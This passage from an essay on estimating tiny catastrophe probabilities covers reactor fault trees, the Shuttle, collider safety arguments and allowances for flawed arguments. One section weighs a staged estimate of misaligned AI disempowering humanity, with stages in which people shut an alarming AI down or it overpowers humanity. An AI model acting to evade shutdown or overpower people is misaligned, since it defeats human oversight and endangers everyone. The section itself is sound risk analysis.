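Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) defended the method, since a tree is only a way of writing down logic, but they were much more critical of how Rasmussen's team had used it.

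Their worst example involved failures with a shared cause. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go into the reactor. The team's figures imply that one rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times. If 1 percent of single-rod failures also make the other two rods fail, all three fail once in a million times.

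The team treated these as a lower and an upper limit and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Nobody had a good reason to prefer either average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit, which lowered the answer by a factor of a thousand, was also absurd because it assumed that the rods had no common weakness at all.

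NRC staff preferred to look at how whole shutdown systems had performed. In 659 reactor-years, tests had found one such system out of action, at a reactor in Germany. With monthly tests, a broken system goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. These figures implied that a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is thin evidence, but data on whole systems reflect causes that disable several parts at once, without a separate estimate for them.

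The reviewers recommended that analysts with so little data give bounds instead of a single number. They added that the bounds have to be reasonably narrow, and that the one-in-a-trillion limit was useless.

### A fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled a range of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The finished study did not single out fire as an important way for an accident to start.

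The team added an appendix that put the chance of this fire leading to a meltdown at 1 in 300. One input was the failure of the last four relief valves after five and a half hours, when the tank of compressed air they shared ran out. The team assumed instead that such valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and so calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the danger greater. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank of fuel. The team's formula would give the car about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on its next tank.

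The operators kept the reactor cool partly with a pump not designed for the purpose, and repaired the valves in time. The study made little allowance for such improvisation, which made its estimate too high, but its treatment of shared causes probably made the estimate too low. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell which error was larger, and would say only that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. This is the most serious doubt for anyone using a tree to defend a low bound, because a tree is worth building only if it can justify a figure below that limit.

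According to the NRC's own history, the Commission accepted the review's findings. *WASH-1400* (1981), a reply from the industry side, compared the study with the experience of commercial and naval reactors. It argued that the study's meltdown estimate could not be too low and that its error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had already partly melted in March 1979. Light-water reactors, the kind the study covered, had probably run for less than 1,000 reactor-years worldwide. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time was at most about 5 percent. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's stated range, it was up to 22 percent. So the accident was evidence for the higher rate over the lower one, but only by about 4 to 1.

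Power reactors of all types have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one meltdown. Leaving aside smaller accidents, five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, at the edge of the range the team gave.

This comparison is rough because Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study didn't cover, and the three Fukushima reactors melted after a single tsunami flooded their backup power, so they are closer to one event than three. American reactors alone have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22 percent. The record suggests that the estimate was too low by a small factor, if at all, which is a good result for a calculation with such bad parts. It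 doesn't show that the method would work for a probability of one in a million, which nobody has enough reactor-years to check.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers did far worse with the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman was on the commission that investigated the loss of the *Challenger* in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

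Feynman also reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 might be fair for mature rockets, and that special care might get the risk slightly below 1 in 100.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 39 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was about one in a million. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'.

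*Challenger* was also a shared-cause failure. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup for the first. A freezing night stiffened both, and hot gas escaped past them. Multiplying the seals' individual failure rates, as if they were independent, would have underestimated the chance of both failing.

### Five stages to an AI catastrophe

Arguments about AI use similar chains, but with judgements in place of failure rates. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6 percent chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone by estimating five ways in which humanity might escape:

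| Way of escaping | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones failed | Chance of disaster still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a superintelligent AI agent | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives it acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods fix its goals | 70% | 8.1% |
| It does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It is unable to overpower humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

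Max Harms objected in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was a case of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's term for arguments that make an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages. Yudkowsky thought people who do this tend not to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages have happened. He thought they also tend to overlook other routes to the same outcome and give every stage a middling probability, so the total falls with each added stage and is under 3 percent after ten stages at 70 percent each.

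A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump roughly even odds at each. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his odds of clearing the remaining three should be much higher.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, since he estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed. He also pointed out that people make the reverse mistake of forgetting that an argument with many uncertain steps needs all of them to be true. Both points are fair, and the number of stages in a chain isn't enough to show that it is wrong.

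The dispute is therefore about particular numbers. The best place to start challenging the 2.6 percent is the chance that later safeguards fail after ordinary training has failed to give an AI acceptable goals. That first failure might mean the problem is harder than we thought, which would make the better methods more likely to fail too. If they fail 60 percent of the time instead of 30, and people fail to shut the AI down 60 percent of the time instead of 40, the total rises from 2.6 to 7.8 percent.

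Other routes to disaster matter even more. Bentham's Bulldog separately gave an 8 percent chance to disaster through people misusing AI, about three times the figure for his whole chain. Harms also described routes that neither number covers well, such as people gradually losing control to AI systems that outcompete them. The 2.6 percent figure may be reasonable for one route, but it leaves out too much to be quoted as the total risk from AI.

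The same trick can also make catastrophe look likely. Harms imagined arguing that humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. If we know little about a year like 2093 and give every year a modest-sounding 99 percent chance of survival, the chance of doom over the century is 63 percent.

A similar mistake is to list only the routes to safety and treat everything left over as disaster. Suppose someone thinks of two safeguards and gives each a 30 percent chance of working if the other fails. The chance of disaster is then 49 percent. With three more safeguards like these, it would be 17 percent. Whoever writes the list can get a high or a low answer by choosing whether to list the routes to safety or the routes to disaster.

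Estimating the whole event directly, as well as by stages, is a useful check. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason often turns up a missing route or a step that depends on another.

### Why uncertain steps give a skewed answer

So far each step has had a single probability, but an analyst may be unsure what that probability is. Her uncertainty has a surprising effect when she multiplies the probabilities together.

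Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps. For each one, she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent, and learning one would tell her nothing about the others. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Steps at 10% | Combinations, out of 16 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
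| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.01% |

The median of the 16 results is 0.81 percent. The mean is 6.25 percent, nearly eight times the median, and two-thirds of it comes from the single combination in the top row. The results are lopsided because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Multiplying by 10 percent cuts the product by a factor of ten, and even multiplying by 100 percent doesn't raise it.

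*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, applied this idea to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Respondents estimated the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The average answers ranged from 57 percent, for the AI's power growing until it disempowers nearly everyone, to 97 percent, for people having strong incentives to build it. The product of the six averages was 18.7 percent. When the same people estimated the probability of the catastrophe directly, their average was 23.2 percent.

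The author then had a computer make 5,000 imaginary forecasts. For each one, it picked one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six. About half of these forecasts came out below 3 percent, and about one in twenty came out at 50 percent or more. The author's headline figure was 1.6 percent, an average taken in log odds, which gives very low forecasts a lot of weight. The ordinary mean was 9.6 percent. (The survey's 18.7 percent was higher because the author had also averaged the answers to each step in log odds, before multiplying.)

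A government deciding whether to allow a technology needs the ordinary mean (6.25 percent in the table), for the same reason it needs an average over rival views.

The median is useful for a different decision, which is how much to spend on research into the risk. In 11 of the 16 combinations the risk is below 1 percent, so research that settled all four steps would probably find a risk that low. The essay's author recommended spending much more to find out whether our world is high-risk or low-risk, and that advice holds whichever average one prefers.

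Rasmussen's team reported medians, which some readers took for means. The gap between the two depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the team's factor of 5 covers the middle 90 percent of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the real uncertainty was a factor of 30, the mean is about 8.5 times the median. So an analyst who understates her uncertainty will also understate the mean, even if her median is right.

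Picking the answers to different steps from different people also assumes that the answers are unrelated. One reader of the essay imagined an optimist who gives all six steps 10 percent and a pessimist who gives them all 99 percent. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random creates views that neither person holds and lowers the average to below 3 percent, because 63 of the 64 possible combinations include at least one of the optimist's low figures.

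The real survey showed a milder version of this. When the author kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean was 17.3 percent instead of 9.6. People who expected one step to go badly tended to expect the same of other steps, probably because their general view of AI influenced all their answers. This is the same problem as with the two generators, and ignoring it lowered the survey estimate by almost half.

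### Scenarios missing from the tree

A tree can include only what somebody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete, and asked for reasonable assurance that the missing parts are small. For a reactor, engineers can get some of that assurance by checking how many recorded minor accidents began in ways the tree already contained.

Analysts of advanced AI have much less to check against. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divided catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They warned against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

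Their remedy is to invent disaster scenarios systematically. One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group with experience in insurance estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to the running total, publishes it and commissions the next scenario. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened there.

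Carpenter and colleagues also modelled how much expected damage an analyst misses by not speculating. If an imagined kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and does ξ damage each time, its expected damage is λ × ξ a year. An analyst who doesn't deliberately speculate will still notice a share π of this, and so underestimates the damage by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 1,000 years on average and kills a million people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of this underestimates the toll by 750 deaths a year.

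The formula assumes that the speculators' estimates are right on average. That is doubtful, because a vivid and detailed story can seem more likely than it is, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Partly to guard against such overestimates, Carpenter and colleagues did not want the people who wrote the scenarios to also estimate their probabilities. They also warned of underestimates, because analysts who have worked through a hundred scenarios may feel that they have covered everything and give too little weight to what nobody has imagined.

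If the listed paths add up to 0.06 percent, a bound of 0.1 percent leaves at most 0.04 percentage points for everything else. The analyst then has to argue that the listed paths account for at least 60 percent of the total risk. A longer list of scenarios supports that claim only if the later ones added much less risk than the earlier ones.

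## Allowing for an error in the argument itself

A probability estimated from past records, measured orbits or a chain of steps is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. An analyst who uses the wrong theory, leaves something important out of her model or makes an arithmetic mistake can still arrive at a very low probability. Anyone who relies on her estimate has to allow for the chance that her argument is wrong.

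Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, so that ¬A means it isn't. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and

> P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She thinks that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion, but the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Her total probability should therefore be about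 a thousand times the report's.

A bound of 0.1 percent is far less extreme than one in a billion, but ordinary doubts about an argument can still push the risk above it. If the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent if it were, the possibility of a flaw alone adds 0.1 percent, which reaches the bound even if a sound argument would prove the catastrophe impossible. If the report's own figure is 0.05 percent and the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, the total stays within the bound only if the risk given a flaw is about 5 percent or less.

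The arithmetic is the same as for rival views, except that the rival view here is that the argument is wrong in some unspecified way. If it is wrong, the reader returns to roughly the probability of catastrophe she would have held without the report. So an argument with a 1 percent chance of being flawed can divide her probability by about 100 at most, however small a probability the argument itself gives. If she started at 10 percent, it can't take her below 0.1 percent.

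People readily allow for this kind of error in less frightening cases. If an election model gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, few people would bet at those odds, because the code might have a bug or someone might have swapped the two candidates when entering the data.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts, each of which can fail. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to a particular case, and the calculation works out what the model implies. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity, decides which bodies to include and where they are, and then computes the path. The theory and the model need only be adequate for the purpose. Newton's theory is not exactly true, but it is accurate enough for many uses.

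> P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation is correct)

Suppose an analyst is 99.9 percent sure of her theory, 99 percent sure of her model and 99.5 percent sure of her calculation. The product is 98.4 percent, which leaves a 1.6 percent chance of a flaw. If the risk of catastrophe would be 10 percent given a flaw, the chance of a flaw alone adds 0.16 percent to the total risk. So even though she is at least 99 percent sure of each part, she can't claim a risk below 0.1 percent.

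To estimate how often people miscalculate, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. In the median study, about 5 percent of drug administrations involved an error, and 15 to 40 percent of the errors were wrong doses, so roughly 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation. Software errors can also go unnoticed, as with a bug in a standard Java search routine that nobody found for nine years because it affected only very long lists.

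Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, is the paper's main example of a bad model. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat.

A model can be far worse than that even when the arithmetic is right. One creationist argument puts the odds against a living cell's parts coming together by chance at 10^4,478,296 to 1, and concludes that a creator must have assembled them. The calculation may be correct, but biologists don't think cells arose in a single random shuffle, so the figure has almost no bearing on whether they evolved.

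Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows how a theory can fail. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of the modern figure. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so he could not have included the heat it produces.

Ord and colleagues used retractions as a rough guide to how often a whole argument is flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in a large database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

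These rates are only a rough guide to errors in risk reports. A nurse on a busy ward works in very different conditions from a physicist with a year to check a calculation. Unintentional errors accounted for only 62 percent of retractions over two decades, so the retraction rate partly measures other problems, such as misconduct. Many mistakes also make no difference to the conclusion. Ord and colleagues mention that about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals were wrong, but most of those errors came from rounding or copying. The Castle Bravo and Kelvin cases show that careful experts can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because Ord and colleagues chose them as examples of failure. On this evidence, it would be hard to defend putting the chance of error in a long and novel argument much below 1 in 1,000, or at any exact figure above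 that.

### A collider and the Moon

Particle physics offers an unusually well-documented case because several people publicly checked the same safety argument. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together at record energies in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that this would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such fears, the physicist Frank Wilczek had called the disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety spread through the media.

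Physicists usually answer such fears with the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are particles that travel through space at enormous speeds. They have been striking the Moon for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any collider can provide. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that the Moon's survival might prove little about the safety of colliders. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up as it hit other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest and survive.

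Dar and colleagues turned instead to the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, and would notice if strangelets were increasing the number by half. From this, they calculated that the collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet.

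The argument depends on the number of heavy nuclei among cosmic rays, the speed at which a strangelet survives a collision, the strength of the galaxy's magnetic field, and much else. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. Adding the chances gives an upper limit, as it did for separate routes to extinction. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the same rule for safety arguments. With 99 percent confidence in each of 30 steps, the chance of a flaw could be as high as 30 percent, and would be 26 percent if the steps were independent.

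The 0.3 percent is the chance of a flaw in the argument, not the chance of a disaster. If the risk of disaster given a flaw were 1 percent, which seems far too high for strangelets, the total risk would be 0.003 percent. That is well below a bound of 0.1 percent, but about 15,000 times the figure Dar and colleagues published.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) pointed out that anyone who claims a bound must be at least as sure of every assumption behind it. He then listed assumptions that could fail. For instance, strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They would then have time to destroy the Earth, but hardly any would survive in space long enough to end up in a star.

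Some of the mistakes were simpler. Dar and colleagues had concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this did not follow, because their bound of 2 in a billion a year allowed a 63 percent chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time. The laboratory's official reviewers also said in their first version that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", though with six billion people alive such a bound would have allowed 600,000 expected deaths. They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent then misstated one of their bounds by a factor of two in his own paper, and corrected it only in 2015.

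In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another gap, that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. This matters little for strangelets, because astronomers would still have seen other planets and stars disappear. It matters more for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and kill all observers before they could see it coming.

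They repaired the argument using the age of the Earth. If catastrophes often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so such catastrophes can't happen much more often than once in a billion years. The official review suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times more likely to cause a disaster than the collider was, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

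Ord and colleagues cite this gap, which went unfixed for five years while physicists relied on the argument. But Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, denied that the repair worked. He argued that if a planet faces the same danger every year after it forms, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive until observers evolve, so we can't infer the size of the danger from the date the Earth formed. He also argued that on the most cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 was only 10. His first objection has less force against vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the date, because vacuum decay would stop new planets from forming as well as destroy old ones. His second objection applies to the final figure whether or not the first one holds.

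All these papers about a tiny risk were written by capable people who knew what was at stake, yet each contained an error or drew a serious objection. None of the errors gave a reason to expect a disaster, but they make it very hard to believe that a new argument of this kind has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake.

### Three layers for the Large Hadron Collider

The next scare was about microscopic black holes. Some theories predicted that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider at CERN might make them. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, responded with an argument in layers, each intended to hold even if the previous one failed.

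The first layer of the argument is that black holes this small should vanish in about 10^−27 seconds. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate energy, and more general quantum principles also imply that something made from ordinary particles can decay back into them.

The second layer covers the case where they don't decay. Most would then carry an electric charge, since they form from charged particles. Cosmic rays would also have made many of them. Because matter slows charged objects, the Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, yet both bodies have survived for billions of years.

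A danger therefore remains only if the black holes are stable and lose their charge. Physicists know of no consistent theory in which that happens, because a black hole would lose its charge by a quantum process much like the one that makes it decay. This makes the argument unusually strong. Backups often share a weakness, but here an error in our quantum theory that broke the first layer would make the second more likely to hold.

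The third layer of the argument applies even then. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a few slow ones from the collider might stay and grow. A collider could make black holes only if gravity becomes unusually strong below some distance, and that distance would affect how fast they grew. If it is under about 20 nanometres, the black holes would take longer to do any noticeable damage to the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

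Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues admired the report's layered argument but thought that it should not settle the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for that figure.

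### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded in a report that it was unreasonable to expect this. They gave no probability, admitted that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work.

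In a 1959 interview, however, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for this figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and called it "far, far too large". Compton's number does not measure the chance that the physicists had left out a reaction that mattered, a possibility the report left open. About eight years after the report, designers at the same laboratory left out such a reaction when they designed the Castle Bravo bomb.

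### What engineers do with their doubts

Software engineers handle the same problem more strictly, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. When they certify a program that shuts down a reactor, they can rarely say how badly it would behave if their evidence for it were wrong, so they assume it would behave as badly as possible.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered an expert who will commit herself to only one statement, that she is 1 − *x* sure that a system's probability of failure is at most *y*. In the worst case, that probability is exactly *y* if she is right, and the system is certain to fail if she is wrong. Her overall probability of failure is therefore at most

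> *y* × (1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is Ord's formula with P(X|¬A) set to 1. The result can never be smaller than *x*, so an expert who wants to claim "below 0.1 percent" needs more than 99.9 percent confidence in her grounds, even if those grounds would show that the system is perfect. If they show only that the probability is below 0.01 percent, she needs 99.91 percent confidence.

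She needs less confidence in her argument if she can defend an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe should the argument be wrong. The table shows the confidence she needs to claim a probability of 0.1 percent when her argument supports 0.01 percent.

| Risk if the grounds are wrong | Confidence needed in the grounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 90.9% |

Bloomfield and colleagues warned that such limits are harder to defend than the worst case. Without such a limit, an expert would need more than 99.999 percent confidence to support a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and they remark that nobody would believe an expert who claimed that much. The 12 specialists who judged a reactor safety system in their experiment were far less confident. Three had serious doubts about the system, and the others were about 90 percent sure that its probability of failure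 was below 1 percent.

Regulators had already used an informal version of this reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its safety software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 times, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators settled for 1 in 1,000, which was enough because they could rely more on a simpler backup system. Later tests supported the weaker figure.

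Testing makes the method much less severe. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any tests, she can claim only that the probability of failure is no more than about 1 percent. That figure falls to 0.085 percent after ten successful tests and 0.057 percent after 50, because a few successes are enough to rule out a system that nearly always fails, the possibility that accounted for most of the 1 percent. A single event that would kill everyone allows no such series of tests, so someone who claims a low probability of extinction can't reduce the initial doubt in this way.

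Even a worst-case estimate depends on a model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a cautious assumption for one claim may not be cautious for another. The usual calculations also treat successive uses of a program as independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change the answer a lot.

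### Could an error make the risk smaller?

A mistake could make a report's figure too high as easily as too low, but correcting a figure that is too low can change the probability far more. If the reported probability is one in a billion, correcting it downwards can remove at most one in a billion, while correcting it upwards can add far more. Similarly, a figure of 0.1 percent can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but rise by up to 99.9.

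The complaint is valid when the argument did not change anyone's initial estimate much. A person who buys one of a billion lottery tickets may be wrong about how the lottery works, but she has no reason to think the error favours her ticket over the others, so her probability of winning stays at about one in a billion.

It also has some force when the figure is a cautious bound rather than a best estimate. Kent stressed that everything in the Brookhaven analyses was consistent with a true risk of zero. If a calculation uses pessimistic assumptions throughout, the real risk may be well below the published figure even if the calculation contains a small mistake. Pessimistic assumptions protect against errors in the inputs, but not against a wrong theory or a process the calculation left out.

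### Pencils, and the formula's own errors

Critics have also said that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel. This answer works for pencils, because nobody has described a way that dropping or not dropping one could destroy the world, but it is less clear that it works for colliders. Kent acknowledged that collider research might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives, which would also count against stopping it.

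The formula itself provides a simpler answer. The argument that pencils are safe may be flawed, but the risk if it is flawed is tiny, because pencils seemed harmless before anyone made the argument. That risk is higher for a new technology that people already had reasons to fear. Under the formula, people can therefore keep dropping pencils, but the technology needs a stronger safety argument.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. Doubt about the paper can change the conclusion when the estimate is closer to a threshold. If a report gives 0.01 percent and the allowance for flaws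 raises it to 0.11 percent, a reader who is only half convinced by the method ends up at 0.06 percent, back below the threshold.

### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

The weakest part of the formula is P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. When the report's own figure is negligible, the final probability is proportional to P(X|¬A), so setting it at 10 percent rather than 0.01 percent makes the final probability 1,000 times higher.

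The choice becomes less arbitrary once people agree what counts as a flaw. If any mistake counts, flaws are common but most are harmless, so the risk given a flaw is low. If only mistakes that destroy the whole case count, flaws are rarer but the risk given one is higher. A critic who combines the high chance of a flaw from the first definition with the high risk from the second will exaggerate the danger. Ord and colleagues come close to this with the Large Hadron Collider. Their 1 in 10,000 is the chance of "any serious error" in the argument, but a serious error in the white dwarf calculation would leave the first two layers intact, so 0.15 percent seems too high for the risk given such an error.

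The official Brookhaven reviewers made a related point in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000). They admitted that specially chosen assumptions could evade their bounds, but noted that this did not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. The failure of a reassuring argument only returns a reader to the opinion she held before it. If she had good reasons to think strangelets very unlikely, she still has them, unless the flaw affects those reasons too.

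It is often easier to work backwards from the claimed risk. An author who puts a 1 percent chance on a flaw in her argument and claims a risk below 0.1 percent doesn't need an exact value for P(X|¬A), only a defense of the claim that it is below 10 percent, or somewhat less if some risk remains even when the argument is sound. Most physicists could easily defend that claim for an experiment like the one at Brookhaven, but when many informed people expect a technology to be dangerous, it may be the hardest part of her case.

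### What a second argument is worth

If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when both are flawed, the chance that both are flawed and a catastrophe occurs is 0.001 percent. But if a tenth of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from a source they share, such as a theory both rely on, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high.

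In the Brookhaven case, Kent warned that a surprise in the theory might weaken both the theoretical reasons for doubting that strangelets exist and the evidence from cosmic rays, because physicists needed theory to interpret that evidence. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby treat each part of a safety argument as adding doubt if the argument needs every part. A second part can remove doubt left by the first only if the two support the same conclusion in different ways.

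Repeating a calculation removes only some kinds of error. Take the analyst with a 0.1 percent chance of a bad theory, 1 percent of a bad model and 0.5 percent of a bad calculation, and suppose that each check catches nine errors in ten of the kind it tests for:

| Checks | Chance of a remaining flaw | Added risk, if a flaw means 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Another team repeats the calculation | 1.1% | 0.11% |
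| Another team also builds its own model | 0.25% | 0.025% |

Both checks together would bring the added risk under 0.1 percent. Repeating the calculation alone wouldn't, because most of the doubt was about the model. Nearly half of the remaining doubt is about the theory, and a third team using the same theory couldn't reduce that part.

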